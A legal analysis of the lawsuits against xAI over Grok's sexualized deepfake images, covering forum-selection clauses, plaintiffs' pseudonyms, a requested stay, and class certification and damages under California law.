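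The plaintiffs' objection to mid-lawsuit revisions seems fair. It would be strange if Doe could lose her choice of court by posting on X months after she sued, and judges can supervise what a defendant sends to potential class members, including new terms that affect a pending case. But X adopted the Texas clause more than a year before Grok altered any of the photos in this case. If xAI could prove that the plaintiffs agreed to that earlier version, it wouldn't need the newer one.

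### A faint notice on Grok's own screens

Six weeks before Judge Pitts ruled, another judge in San Jose kept a different case against xAI in California. Austin Skaggs, who used Grok for questions about his health and finances, says that xAI disclosed private information to third parties. He filed a proposed class action in May 2026. A week later, xAI moved to transfer it based on its terms of service, which also name courts in northern Texas.

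Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused on 13 August. PPC Land (2026), a site that covers the marketing industry, describes the screens she examined. The sign-up page was black, with four buttons for creating an account. Below them were a line for people who already had an account, an empty space, and then a grey sentence about the terms, with links in white. Freeman reasoned that new users would stop reading at the line for existing users because it didn't apply to them. She also found that grey and white were too similar for the links to stand out.

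xAI said the notice on the chat screen was directly beneath the box where users type. Freeman called this "patently untrue". The box was in the top third of the page and the notice was at the very bottom. Only their colour marked the notice's links as links.

She did agree with xAI that Skaggs should have expected some terms to apply, because he had chosen to open an account that Grok didn't require and had used it repeatedly. But she found that this wasn't enough without a visible notice. Goldman thinks she was right about the screens and that xAI could have fixed them easily.

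*Skaggs v. X.AI* is of limited help to the *Doe* plaintiffs, even though both cases are against xAI, because Freeman was judging Grok's own website. The three plaintiffs posted their photos on X, which has different screens and notices, and xAI wants to hold them to X's terms.

### The banner on X

The closer comparison is *Doe v. X Corp.*, brought by a different Doe, which a judge in the same district sent to Texas on 6 November 2025. According to PPC Land, X's links to its terms were blue and appeared between the buttons a user would click. X had also displayed a banner about the updated terms during a month-long notice period, and the press had covered the change. This resembles what xAI says the *Doe* plaintiffs saw, so the decision is xAI's best precedent on notice.

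Other judges have followed the November decision. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held in *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp., et al* that the decision governed, and it transferred the case.

xAI told Judge Pitts that three judges in his district had already enforced X's clause. They appear to be the judges in *Doe v. X Corp.*, *Trupia* and the antitrust suit, which Eliza Labs brought. That record is thinner than it sounds. Trupia acknowledged the clause in his complaint and never opposed the transfer, and Eliza Labs conceded that it had seen the terms. Only *Doe v. X Corp.* seems to have tested whether X gave enough notice. None of the three decisions bound Judge Pitts.

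### Ashley St. Clair's case

Ashley St. Clair, the influencer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January 2026, eight days before Jane Doe filed her complaint. She alleges that Grok altered real photos of her, some from her childhood, into sexual images that people shared on X. She had asked publicly and privately for the images to be removed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026).

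xAI moved the case to federal court in New York and sued her in northern Texas. It claimed that she had broken her user agreement by suing in New York at all. The Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review identifies the contract as X's user agreement, as does Nolan. Press reports often call xAI's case a countersuit, but xAI filed it as a separate lawsuit in another state, so St. Clair had to defend herself in Texas while pursuing her own claims in New York.

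The theory behind such a suit has some legal support. Someone who breaks a promise about where to sue may force the other side to pay lawyers in the wrong place, and courts have sometimes awarded those fees as damages. Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, used the same theory against X, accusing it of breaking an earlier version of its terms by suing the group outside California. An order in that case, which Courthouse News (2025) published, cites several decisions that allow fees as damages.

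However, the prospect of owing the company's legal fees could stop a person from suing over sexual images of herself. St. Clair told Nolan that xAI's suit was "ridiculous". She argued that X's terms don't apply because her complaint concerns images that others made of her without consent, not her own use of the platform. In April she asked the Texas court, where O'Connor is the judge, to dismiss xAI's suit as "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026).

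Within days of the start of St. Clair's New York case, the federal judge asked the parties why he shouldn't send it to Texas and refused to grant her immediate protection, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI's Removal* (2026). He did order xAI to explain why he shouldn't grant an injunction later. On 23 June he enforced the Texas clause. St. Clair had conceded seeing the terms, so she could not use the argument that later worked for Skaggs.

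She asked the federal appeals court in New York for a writ of mandamus to undo the transfer. In July the trial judge refused to delay the move in the meantime because her petition had not been shown likely to succeed, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). On 10 August xAI asked the Texas court to let its own suit against her continue, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. The press has reported no decision since then on her petition or on whether xAI's suit can continue, and no similar suit by xAI against Jane Doe or the other three plaintiffs.

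| | *Skaggs* | *Doe v. X Corp.* | *St. Clair* | *Doe v. X.AI* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company sued | xAI | X | xAI | xAI |
| Terms at issue | xAI's | X's | X's, in most reports | X's |
| Evidence of notice | Faint text at the bottom of two screens | Blue links, a month-long banner and press coverage | She conceded seeing the terms | "Got it" clicks and continued use |
| Result | Stayed in California | Sent to Texas | Sent to Texas | Stayed in California |

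### Whether xAI can enforce X's contract

Skaggs had dealt directly with xAI, and the plaintiff in *Doe v. X Corp.* had sued the company that wrote the terms. But Jane Doe is suing xAI, and the contract she allegedly accepted is with X. Although the two companies have belonged to the same group since 2025, a company can't automatically enforce an affiliate's contracts.

The Ninth Circuit sometimes lets a company enforce a forum clause in a contract it did not sign. In *Manetti-Farrow v. Gucci America* (1988), a distributor sued several Gucci companies, most of which had not signed its contract. The court let all of them rely on the contract's forum clause because their alleged conduct was closely related to the contractual relationship. xAI can argue that Grok is just as closely related to X's contract with its users, since they reach @grok through X, Grok takes photos from X posts, and the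 results appear on X. Its argument would be stronger if the version of X's terms that applied in January expressly covered disputes with affiliates.

This argument could hurt xAI later. One weakness in Doe's defamation claim is that she sent most of her complaints about the picture to X, which she isn't suing. But the more closely xAI ties itself to X to use X's contract, the harder it will be for xAI to maintain that it learned nothing from those complaints.

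Another dispute, which St. Clair raised in public, is whether the forum clause covers these claims at all. Forum clauses often cover disputes "relating to" a service, and the Ninth Circuit held in *Sun v. Advanced China Healthcare* (2018) that those words require only some logical or causal connection. Doe posted her photo on X, and Grok posted the altered version underneath it, so a connection is easy to find. Her best reply is that she would have the same claims if she had never opened an account and a friend had posted the photo. Nothing she alleges depends on a promise in X's terms. I find that persuasive as a matter of fairness, but a broadly worded clause would probably defeat it.

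### The plaintiff who is not alleged to use X

None of this works against South Carolina Roe, because nobody alleges that she uses X. The person who allegedly made the images may have accepted terms in order to use Grok, but couldn't sign away Roe's choice of court.

Courts sometimes hold people to contracts they never signed, usually because those people have a close business relationship with a signer or are claiming a benefit under the contract. Neither applies to Roe. She is suing over what another person and a chatbot allegedly did to pictures of her, and her claims would be the same if X had no terms of service.

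xAI could still have sought to move her claims on grounds of convenience. Without a valid clause, however, a judge gives weight to the plaintiff's own choice of court and asks where the witnesses and records are. xAI's Palo Alto address is a short drive from the courthouse in San Jose.

If the contract had bound the other three plaintiffs but not Roe, Judge Pitts would have faced an awkward choice. He could have sent the three to Texas and kept Roe's claims in California, but then two courts would have examined the same software and questioned the same engineers. Keeping everyone in California would have released the three from their agreement, while sending everyone to Texas would have imposed it on Roe, who never made it. Splitting the case would have respected the contract best, but it would also have been the most expensive option for everybody, including xAI.

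Grok could alter any photo a user gave it, including photos of people who had never used X. The class Doe proposed in January includes these people, so the difficulty extends beyond one plaintiff.

### The request to pause the case

KQED reported that xAI also wanted the case paused "during related criminal proceedings under federal law", but did not name the statute the company invoked. Those proceedings are presumably against the person arrested over the images of Roe.

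Section 3509(k) of title 18 of the United States Code, part of a law on child victims and witnesses, best fits the request. It applies when someone has a claim for an injury to a child and there is a pending criminal case about the same events in which the child is the victim. The civil case must wait until the trial court has finished with the criminal one. Lawyers may not mention the civil case during the prosecution, which keeps the defence from suggesting to jurors that the child wants money. If every condition is met, the judge has little discretion.

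If xAI relied on this section, the plaintiffs could answer that Roe is no longer a child. The law defines a child as someone under 18, and Roe's allegations concern pictures of her "as a minor", which implies that she is now an adult. xAI could respond that the images still depict a child, and that prosecutors shouldn't have to compete with a civil case for the same evidence. The plaintiffs could also argue that Roe's claim against xAI concerns how the company built Grok, while the criminal case concerns what one user did with it. That argument looks weaker because both cases arise from the same images.

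The other three plaintiffs have nothing to do with the criminal case. The statute refers to pausing "the civil action", which xAI could read as the whole lawsuit. On that reading, Jane Doe would have to wait for the trial of a stranger over pictures of someone else. Judge Pitts could have avoided that result by separating Roe's claims and pausing only those.

A judge can also pause a case without a statute. In *Keating v. Office of Thrift Supervision* (1995), the Ninth Circuit told judges to consider mainly how much the civil case would threaten the defendant's right against self-incrimination. They also weigh the harm of delay to the plaintiff and the interests of the court, other people and the public. These factors offer xAI little support. No report describes it as a defendant in the criminal case, and American companies have no such right. The accused person does, but Roe's lawyers could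 question xAI's engineers and collect its records long before they needed that person's testimony.

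## Suing under a pseudonym

Judge Pitts denied xAI's request to make the four plaintiffs use their real names in the public court file, two months before he refused to move or pause the case. If he had granted it, some of them might have dropped out, because a person who sues over a humiliating picture under her own name gives strangers a reason to look for it and a way to find it.

### Why courts normally require real names

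Rule 10(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the title of every complaint to name all the parties. Judges allow pseudonyms only in "an unusual case", a phrase *Roe 1 v. United States* (E.D. Cal. 2020) quotes from an earlier decision.

Open proceedings let the public watch how judges use their power. They also improve testimony, according to the District of Hawaii's *Doe et al v. Kamehameha Schools/Bernice Pauahi Bishop Estate et al* (2008). A witness has more reason to be truthful if people who know the facts can learn what she said. Some of those people may also come forward with evidence neither side knew about.

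Another reason is fairness to the defendant. The law professor Eugene Volokh (2026) argues that it can be unfair to name the defendant but not the plaintiff, especially when she accuses him of sexual assault, because the accusation stigmatises him too. That argument is weaker for xAI because it is a company and was already at the centre of a public controversy over Grok's images when Doe sued.

### The Ninth Circuit's test

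The exception Judge Pitts applied comes from the Ninth Circuit's *Does v. Advanced Textile Corp* (2000). Foreign garment workers on the Pacific island of Saipan, most of them from China, sued their employers over pay and working conditions. They feared that if their names came out, they would lose their jobs, be deported, and be imprisoned by China. The trial judge refused to let them sue anonymously, but the appeals court reversed that decision.

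Under *Advanced Textile*, a plaintiff may use a pseudonym when her need for it outweighs the harm to the other side and the public's interest in knowing who she is. The Western District of Washington's *Cara v. Salley* (2023) lists the situations in which courts have allowed it. Two are relevant to Doe: a risk that others will retaliate against her physically or mentally, and a matter that is "sensitive and highly personal". If she relies on the risk of retaliation, the judge weighs five factors:

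1. how severe the threatened harm is
2. whether her fear of it is reasonable
3. how vulnerable she is to retaliation
4. whether a pseudonym would prejudice the other side
5. what the public interest requires

The first two matter most, and a plaintiff must satisfy both. In *Doe v. Kamehameha Schools*, which began in Hawaii, four children challenged a private school's preference for Native Hawaiian applicants, and their parents pointed to threatening comments online. Beezer (2010) upheld a decision that the children had to use their names. The harm they feared was severe, but the trial court had reasonably concluded that people often post threats online that they never intend to carry out.

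More recently, on 21 May 2026, while xAI was opposing pseudonyms in San Jose, the Ninth Circuit ruled against a plaintiff's use of a pseudonym in *Doe v. Ventura Unified School District*. The plaintiff, a mother who objected to California's school vaccination law on religious grounds, feared harassment and social stigma. Two of the three judges held that she had offered only "bare assertions" about what could happen, and that being linked to an unpopular opinion was not severe harm without evidence that it would lead to a serious injury. She also hadn't agreed to tell every defendant who she was. The dissenting judge thought the majority had given too little weight to the private nature of her beliefs and to her young son, whom people could identify through her. The decision is not binding precedent, but it shows how much evidence the judges expected.

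A transfer to Texas could have reopened the question under a different test. The Fifth Circuit gives considerable weight to three factors: whether the plaintiff is challenging the government, whether she must reveal information "of the utmost intimacy", and whether she must admit that she intends to break the law. Doe could have relied only on the second.

Courts elsewhere have been strict about pseudonyms even in cases about sexual matters. Bloomberg Law (2026) reported that in February 2026 a federal court in South Carolina refused a pseudonym to a saleswoman who alleged sexual harassment at work. The court accepted that her allegations were sensitive but found that she had not sufficiently shown a risk of further retaliation.

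### What xAI argued

In May, xAI asked Judge Pitts to require the plaintiffs to use their real names, arguing that they had not shown they needed pseudonyms to protect their privacy (Curley, 2026, *Musk's XAI Opposes Anonymity In Deepfake Suit*). WIRED reported in June that xAI also argued that the public could not see the court's copies of the images, which were under seal, and that being known as someone in a deepfake carried no stigma in itself.

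The point about stigma has some merit. Naming Doe in the lawsuit would also make public that the picture was fake, which is what she told acquaintances in January. Nobody should think less of her because a stranger used Grok to alter her photo.

But the seal covers only the court's copies. Anyone who saved the picture from X could still have it, and someone who learned Doe's name from the news might look for it. Her lawyers had already warned in *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* that such images may appear in places where viewers can't tell whether they are real. People can also feel humiliated by a picture that everyone knows is fake.

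xAI also argued that pseudonyms would complicate its interviews with witnesses and raise its costs, according to internetcases. That concern is real. The company may want to ask Doe's co-workers whether any of them took the picture for a genuine photo, and it can't do that without telling them who she is. A court order can let its lawyers reveal her name to particular witnesses, who must then keep it private. It is harder to make up for the loss of witnesses who would have contacted xAI after reading her name in the news. Those witnesses matter less here than in many cases, though, because xAI's and X's own records should show most of what happened.

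The plaintiffs supported their request with sworn statements and offered to give xAI their names privately. The offer removed one of the problems that had counted against the mother in *Ventura*. It also matched what another judge in the Northern District of California had required in August 2025 in *Doe v. Tea Dating Advice, Inc.* That judge let a woman suing the company behind Tea, a dating-safety app, use a pseudonym because naming her might lead to harassment, but required her to tell the company who she was.

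### The motion against one plaintiff

xAI also filed a separate motion to make one plaintiff use her real name. It's unclear which plaintiff it meant. Internetcases identifies her as South Carolina Roe. Mealey's describes her as someone whom the court had already allowed to use a pseudonym, which may fit Jane Doe better because she had been in the case since January. Jane Doe is also from South Carolina, so it would be easy to confuse the two.

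If xAI meant Roe, it chose the plaintiff with the most sensitive allegations, which involve sexual images of her as a minor. The Federal Rules normally let a child appear under initials, but not an adult suing over something that happened to her as a child, so Roe would have needed the judge's permission like any other adult plaintiff.

Courts are used to such requests. A woman who appears in a series of child sexual abuse images, called "Lily" in the court papers, asked the Southern District of California to let her use a pseudonym when she sued a man convicted of possessing the images. The U.S. Supreme Court referred to another victim only as "Amy" in *Paroline v. United States* (2014).

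### The order of 30 July

Judge Pitts granted the plaintiffs' request and denied xAI's separate motion. Internetcases gives the fullest public account of his reasons.

**Severity.** He found that the deepfakes could cause emotional distress and damage the plaintiffs' reputations and employment. These harms are broader than the physical danger in many pseudonym cases, but *Advanced Textile* also involved people who feared for their jobs.

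**Reasonableness.** Harassment campaigns had commonly followed public criticism of Grok's ability to make deepfakes, so he found it reasonable for the plaintiffs to expect the same. This is the main difference from *Ventura*, where the mother had no comparable evidence about people in her position. The plaintiffs are not well known, unlike many of the critics who attract such campaigns, and xAI could object on that ground. But they are suing one of Elon Musk's companies in a case that the national press follows, so a named plaintiff would soon become known.

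**Vulnerability.** Judges considering vulnerability often look at things like a plaintiff's age or her dependence on an employer. In this case, the judge found the plaintiffs particularly vulnerable because people who learned their names could use Grok, the defendant's own product, to make more deepfakes of them.

This finding also counters the reasoning on which the children in Hawaii lost. Most people who threaten a child online would have to leave home to carry out the threat, and few do. But someone could humiliate Doe with only her name, a photo found by searching for that name, and a few minutes in an image editor.

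The weak point is whether Grok would still make the picture. xAI could avoid the finding by showing that it had blocked the methods that still worked after X's January limits. But that evidence would support Doe's argument that a safer design was feasible all along.

A pseudonym can't protect someone from people who already know who she is. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why the Pseudonymity in Doe v. OpenAI?* (2026) raises this issue about a woman who says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT while stalking her. In *Doe v. X.AI*, the stranger who asked for Doe's picture has already seen her X account. The danger to her comes from the much larger number of people who would first hear of her through the lawsuit.

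**Prejudice.** xAI had not shown that pseudonyms would significantly increase its costs. The pseudonyms apply only to public filings, so the company can still learn who the plaintiffs are and question them.

**Public interest.** Internetcases reports that xAI argued the public had an interest in knowing the plaintiffs' names, but it does not report how the judge responded. He evidently thought the other factors outweighed that interest. The public can examine how xAI built Grok without knowing whose photo it altered. However, the majority in *Ventura* warned that this does not settle the issue, because openness has value beyond helping people follow the legal arguments.

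The judge also relied on how sensitive and highly personal the claims are. Naming the plaintiffs could lead other people to find and view the images, which would make the original harm much worse. This is a strong answer to xAI's point about the seal, because the seal doesn't cover copies outside the courthouse.

Congress had the same concern when it created the federal right to sue over intimate images, and the statute expressly lets a judge protect the identity of a plaintiff who uses a pseudonym. Doe's bikini picture probably falls outside that statute, so she had to rely on the general test.

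### What could still change

The order does not guarantee the plaintiffs anonymity for the whole case. Prison Legal News' *Ninth Circuit Discusses Anonymous Party Requirements* notes that under *Advanced Textile* the balance may change as a case goes on.

During discovery, xAI can identify the plaintiffs and investigate their accounts. If it finds an important witness whom it can't question properly without making a name public, it will have a better argument against the use of pseudonyms than it had in July.

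At trial, jurors who hear a plaintiff called "Jane Doe" may assume that the judge already believes xAI hurt her. Judge Pitts said he could address this through jury instructions and trial procedures, or by requiring the plaintiffs to use their full names. That requirement could weaken them in settlement talks, because a plaintiff who expects to be named at trial has a reason to accept less money beforehand.

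A pseudonym also fails if other details in the public file reveal who someone is. Two days before a later hearing, the plaintiffs asked the judge to close the courtroom for any argument that would identify one of them or discuss sealed exhibits, KQED reported. Closing the courtroom restricts the public much more than a pseudonym does, because it keeps people from hearing part of the argument as well as from learning a name. A judge can often avoid this by having the lawyers refer to sealed pages without reading them aloud.

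### If the plaintiff were already famous

Some people, including Ashley St. Clair, have sued over Grok's images under their own names. Jess Asato, a member of the British Parliament, did the same in London, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). Neither choice shows how an American judge would treat a famous person's request for a pseudonym.

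Such a person would have trouble with the vulnerability factor as Judge Pitts applied it. Strangers already know her name and can find hundreds of photos of her, so hiding her name in one lawsuit would do little to stop them from making more deepfakes. If she had publicly complained about the images, a pseudonym would protect almost nothing. Her legal complaint might also be hard to write without identifying her.

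The argument about finding existing images could, however, favour a famous plaintiff. If only a few people had seen a deepfake of a well-known actor, suing in her own name would lead many more to look for it. She would have more to lose from publicity than Doe, whose name would mean nothing to most readers. A judge should therefore ask how widely people already connect the picture with her, not just whether she is famous. The public interest in knowing her name would be stronger if she held office and the images concerned her public role.

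### If nobody had posted the image

South Carolina Roe's images never appeared on X, so xAI's point about the seal is strongest against her. If the only copies are with the authorities and under seal, learning her name won't help a stranger find them. But the person who allegedly made them may have shared them elsewhere, and any risk of exposure is more serious because they show her as a minor.

An adult whom Grok had shown in a bikini would have a weaker case for a pseudonym if the edited image had stayed private, because there would be no public copy to find and the image would be less sensitive. She could still argue that people would use Grok to make new pictures of her, since that danger doesn't depend on whether the old one was public.

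Taken alone, that reasoning would let almost anyone sue xAI anonymously, since Grok can alter a photo of someone with a billing complaint as easily as a photo of Doe. The exception is narrower because the plaintiff's fear must also be reasonable. Austin Skaggs sued xAI under his own name over the alleged disclosure of his private information, and nothing reported about his case suggests that people would respond by making sexual deepfakes of him. The adult with the private bikini edit would be suing over the same practice whose critics had been harassed, so she would probably keep her pseudonym, at least until trial.

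## One lawsuit for everyone depicted, and what it could win

The four plaintiffs want to sue on behalf of everyone depicted in Grok's "undressing" images. Judge Pitts has not decided whether they may, and the press has not reported a request to certify a class. If he certifies one for damages, the outcome will bind every member who doesn't opt out, including people who never heard of the case. If he refuses, the four can still pursue their own claims, but everyone else will have to sue separately or give up theirs.

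### The two proposed groups

In January, Berger Montague proposed a class of everyone in the United States "depicted in sexualized or revealing deepfakes created and disseminated by Grok without their consent". The fallback South Carolina subclass is defined the same way but limited to people in that state. Its members would not have the three claims that exist only under California law, including the one with the $750 minimum.

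Both groups cover people depicted "within the statute of limitations", the legal deadline for suing, so the start date depends on the claim. California allows one year to sue for defamation and four for unfair competition. A defamation class would therefore go back to January 2025, and an unfair competition class would cover Grok's whole existence.

The word "revealing" may cause more trouble, because people need to be able to tell whether they belong to a class. In late January, @grok was still putting women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and people could reasonably disagree about whether those are revealing. Listing kinds of clothing in the definition would help. The amended complaint may already have a better definition.

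### What Rule 23 requires

Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs class actions in federal court. As Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* sets out, every class must meet four requirements:

1. **Numbers.** The group is too large for everyone to join the suit individually.
2. **Common questions.** The members share questions of law or fact.
3. **Typical claims.** The representatives' claims are typical of the group's.
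4. **Adequate representation.** The representatives will protect the group's interests fairly.

To win damages for the group, the plaintiffs must also show that common questions predominate over individual ones and that a class action is better than the alternatives. They must support all of this with evidence.

Judges often find that forty people are enough for a class action, so the "hundreds" in the January complaint would be enough for the nationwide class. The South Carolina group is less certain to be large enough. The state has about 1.6% of the country's population, so a class of 500 would include about eight South Carolinians if Grok's users had targeted people evenly across the country. Doe's lawyers estimate "hundreds" for each group, but at that rate even 200 people in South Carolina would mean more than 12,000 nationwide.

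A common question is one whose answer resolves something central to everyone's claim at once. The Supreme Court set that standard in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), when it refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion decisions made by thousands of local managers. In Doe's case, one company built and ran Grok, so whether xAI left out a feasible safeguard should have the same answer for nearly everyone. A single significant question is enough. Some of the thirteen that her lawyers list are less promising, such as whether the deepfakes were "defamatory on their face", which depends on what each picture showed.

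Doe's claims look typical of those of other people whom @grok depicted in bikinis, but her interests may conflict with those of class members who lost more money. Her lawyers call individual losses "relatively modest" to show why people need a class action. Someone who lost her job over a much more explicit picture might have a far larger claim, and a class judgment could stop her from suing over it later. She could opt out of a damages class, but only if she heard about the case in time.

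Predominance is the requirement the plaintiffs are most likely to fail. The negligence and design defect claims are much better suited to a class action than the distress claim, because most of the evidence would concern what xAI knew and how it built Grok. But those claims face the objection that nobody suffered a physical injury. For the distress claim, each person must prove that her own distress was severe. A judge could certify some claims and reject others, or have one jury decide the shared questions and leave each person's losses for later.

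### Five hard cases

Someone who asked Grok to edit her own photo is outside the class definition, but separating her from the others could require individual questions. In *True Health v. McKesson* (2018), a case about unwanted faxes, the Ninth Circuit refused to let McKesson defeat a class by speculating that recipients had consented. It considered only the consent defences McKesson had evidence for. The ruling is of limited help to Doe, because McKesson had to prove consent, whereas a plaintiff suing over her likeness must prove that she didn't consent. Her lawyers could exclude every image where the same account posted the photo and made the request. Consenting friends who edited each other's photos as a joke would be harder to identify.

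**A public figure** fits the class definition, and her criticisms of Grok's design would be the same as Doe's. Her defamation claim would differ because she would have to prove that xAI knew the picture was false or had serious doubts about it. xAI could also defend some pictures of politicians as satire. Her likeness may be worth far more than $750, which gives her a reason to opt out. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh has already sued on her own, so Doe's lawyers exaggerate when they call individual redress "virtually impossible".

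The January class definition covers anyone "depicted", even if the picture hides her face, but California's likeness statute applies only if people can identify her. Another proposed class action against xAI, over images of minors, covers only people whose faces or other distinguishing features are "reasonably identifiable", according to Top Class Actions (2026). Doe's lawyers could borrow that wording, but they should also include people viewers could identify from the account name above the original photo.

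Someone who never learned of the image can't have been distressed by it, but other people may still have thought less of her. Whether she could recover anything may depend on *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which the Supreme Court required every class member to have a concrete injury before receiving damages. A credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Court allowed recovery for the 1,853 whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses, but not for the 6,332 whose files it had kept. A picture that strangers viewed on X resembles the reports the agency sent out, while one that nobody opened is more like the files it kept, so X's view counts could matter a great deal.

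If the court certifies a damages class, it must send individual notice to members whom the parties can identify with reasonable effort, so she might learn about the picture from the lawsuit. The notice should at least let her take part without having to look at the picture.

Roe's image never reached X. In the suit over images of minors, the plaintiffs allege that people who used Grok to make such images traded them with others online, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Doe's class definition covers only images that Grok itself disseminated, so it leaves out images that only users spread. Doe's lawyers could drop the words "and disseminated", but then the class members would no longer share the public posting that makes Grok unusual. A separate subclass with Roe as its representative would fit better.

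### Finding the members

Doe's lawyers say they don't know how many class members there are. They ask the court to order xAI to identify the victims under the court's supervision.

Identifying class members looks feasible for public posts. X's records should connect each @grok image to the request, the original photo and the account that posted that photo. X isn't a defendant, but the plaintiffs can subpoena its records. xAI could use a classifier to find the revealing images, exclude those that people requested of themselves, and contact the remaining account holders in the United States.

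This method would miss some people. The account holder may have posted a photo of a friend, and X may not know where either of them lives. If X or xAI has deleted the image or the request, the link could be gone.

Private images are much harder to trace to the people they show. In a statement published by her lawyers, Lieff Cabraser, a plaintiff in the suit over images of minors says xAI had "everything they needed" to help the police find the person who had used Grok on her photos. Even if she is right, records that identify a user don't necessarily identify the person in the photo. Facial recognition might, but it would mean searching for the faces of people who had already lost control of their pictures.

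The plaintiffs don't need a perfect method of identifying class members before the court certifies the class. In *Briseno v. ConAgra* (2017), the Ninth Circuit let buyers of cooking oil sue as a class even though few would have kept a receipt. After certification, people can come forward with claims, and the company can check and dispute them.

### Why state laws threaten a nationwide class

A trial for people across the country is manageable only if one state's law applies to all of them, or if the states' laws are similar enough to group together. In *Mazza v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc.* (2012), drivers who had bought or leased cars in 44 states said Honda had misled them about a system that warned of collisions and applied the brakes. Judges Gould and Nelson disagreed about whether California law could cover all of these drivers, and Gould, writing for the Ninth Circuit's majority,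 threw out the nationwide class.

Under *Mazza*, Doe would first have to show that California has significant connections to every member's claim. She probably can, because xAI has its principal address there and she alleges that the employees who run Grok work there. xAI could still argue for other states' laws in three steps:

1. The laws differ in ways that could change the result.
2. The other states have a real interest in applying their own laws.
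3. Ignoring those interests would do more damage than ignoring California's.

xAI should manage the first step easily. New York recognises no judge-made right of privacy, for example, and Nebraska doesn't allow punitive damages.

The other steps are less settled. Gould gave the most weight to the state where the last event necessary for liability happened. For Honda's customers, that was where they saw the advertising and bought or leased a car. xAI could argue that the last event in Doe's case was someone in South Carolina looking at the picture. Her lawyers would argue that it was Grok's public post, which came from a system that xAI ran from California.

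They can also distinguish the two cases. Gould reasoned that states may limit consumer protection to attract business and keep prices down. Doe bought nothing, and South Carolina gains little by limiting what its own resident can recover from a company in California. Judge Nelson argued in dissent that California has a compelling interest in regulating companies that operate there. That view would help Doe, but the majority's decision binds Judge Pitts.

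Gould did not rule out a class limited to California, or subclasses for different states. None of the four plaintiffs appears to live in California, so the lawyers would need to find a Californian to represent a California class. Judging by their pseudonyms, the plaintiffs could represent subclasses for South Carolina, Ohio and New Jersey.

A nationwide settlement would be easier than a nationwide trial. In 2019 the full Ninth Circuit approved one with Hyundai and Kia over fuel economy, although the trial judge had not compared the states' laws. Those who objected had not shown that any law other than California's should apply.

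### What the damages would have to add up to

If the class had 500 members and each received the $750 minimum, xAI would pay $375,000. That is 7.5% of the $5 million a class action must exceed to be in federal court under the law Doe relies on.

| Members | Total at $750 each | Average award that would reach $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100, the fewest the law allows | $75,000 | $50,000 |
| 500 | $375,000 | $10,000 |
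| 999, the most that "hundreds" could mean | $749,250 | about $5,005 |
| 6,667 | $5,000,250 | about $750 |

With 500 members, the average award would have to be more than $10,000. The likeness statute gives each person her actual losses or the $750 minimum, whichever is greater.

Lost wages would contribute little. Five hours at $20 an hour, for example, come to $100. Most of the money would have to come from compensation for distress and damaged reputation, and from punitive damages. If a jury awarded punitive damages of four times the compensation, average compensation of just over $2,000 would be enough.

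These sums don't show that Doe is in the wrong court. The $5 million threshold concerns the amount in dispute, and a judge would normally dismiss the case only if the plaintiffs clearly could not recover that much. Her lawyers can count punitive damages and some legal fees toward that amount. But to reach it with a class of a few hundred, they have to rely on losses that vary from person to person, and those losses make certification difficult.

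Each person would probably collect the $750 minimum only once, however many images depict them, so multiplying it by the estimated three million images, which gives $2.25 billion, would probably overstate the total. The plaintiff whom Lieff Cabraser quotes says there were thousands of images of her alone.

A settlement may pay people less than the minimum. In *Fraley v. Facebook*, users sued under the same statute after Facebook put their names and photos in ads shown to their friends. In 2013, a judge in the Northern District of California approved a $20 million settlement that paid about $15 to each person who filed a claim. The class in *Fraley* was enormous, so a smaller group with more serious injuries should be able to ask for much more per person.

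### Five unpaid hours and the Unfair Competition Law

California's Unfair Competition Law forbids business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Doe's lawyers say xAI acted unlawfully by violating the likeness statute and the state constitution, and unfairly because the practice harmed people and had no useful purpose. They don't have to prove that xAI was careless or meant harm.

Since 2004, when voters approved Proposition 64, private plaintiffs have had to show that they "lost money or property" because of the practice. Doe's clearest loss is about five hours' pay. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an association of doctors could meet the requirement because its paid staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy. By the same reasoning, an employee who goes unpaid while dealing with a problem should also count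 as having lost money.

xAI can object that Doe had not yet earned those wages and that nobody made her miss work. That objection is strongest for the time she spent coping with stress. The time she spent trying to get the picture removed is much closer to the association's work, so she probably meets the requirement, though narrowly. She has another argument in an early *Fraley* ruling, which accepted that people could lose money when a company used their likenesses without paying them.

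Meeting that requirement would let her sue, but it wouldn't entitle her to the five hours' pay. The law firm CDF Labor Law (2021) explains that private plaintiffs under this law can get an order to stop the practice and recover money the defendant took from them, but not damages. In *Lee v. Luxottica Retail North America Inc*, a California appeals court held that an optometrist could not use the law to recover income he had expected but not earned. xAI never received Doe's wages, so it has none to return.

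The same limit undermines her demand for xAI's revenue. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), a company stood to earn a commission of more than $30 million if South Korea bought a radar system from the manufacturer it represented. It alleged that Lockheed's side had won the contract with bribes and sexual favours, and asked for Lockheed's profits. The California Supreme Court refused because the company had never owned that money. The California Court of Appeal's *Madrid v. Perot Sys. Corp* (2005) likewise limited recovery to money or property in which the plaintiff has an ownership interest.

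Doe's lawyers ask for revenue that xAI "wrongfully obtained from them", meaning the plaintiffs and the class. But subscribers paid xAI, and nothing suggests that the people in the pictures paid for them. The appeals court held in *Feitelberg v. Credit Suisse First Boston* that suing as a class doesn't solve this problem. Doe faces another obstacle in federal court. In *Sonner v. Premier Nutrition* (2020), the Ninth Circuit refused to order repayment under this law because the plaintiff had not shown that ordinary damages would be inadequate, and Doe seeks ordinary damages on most of her other claims.

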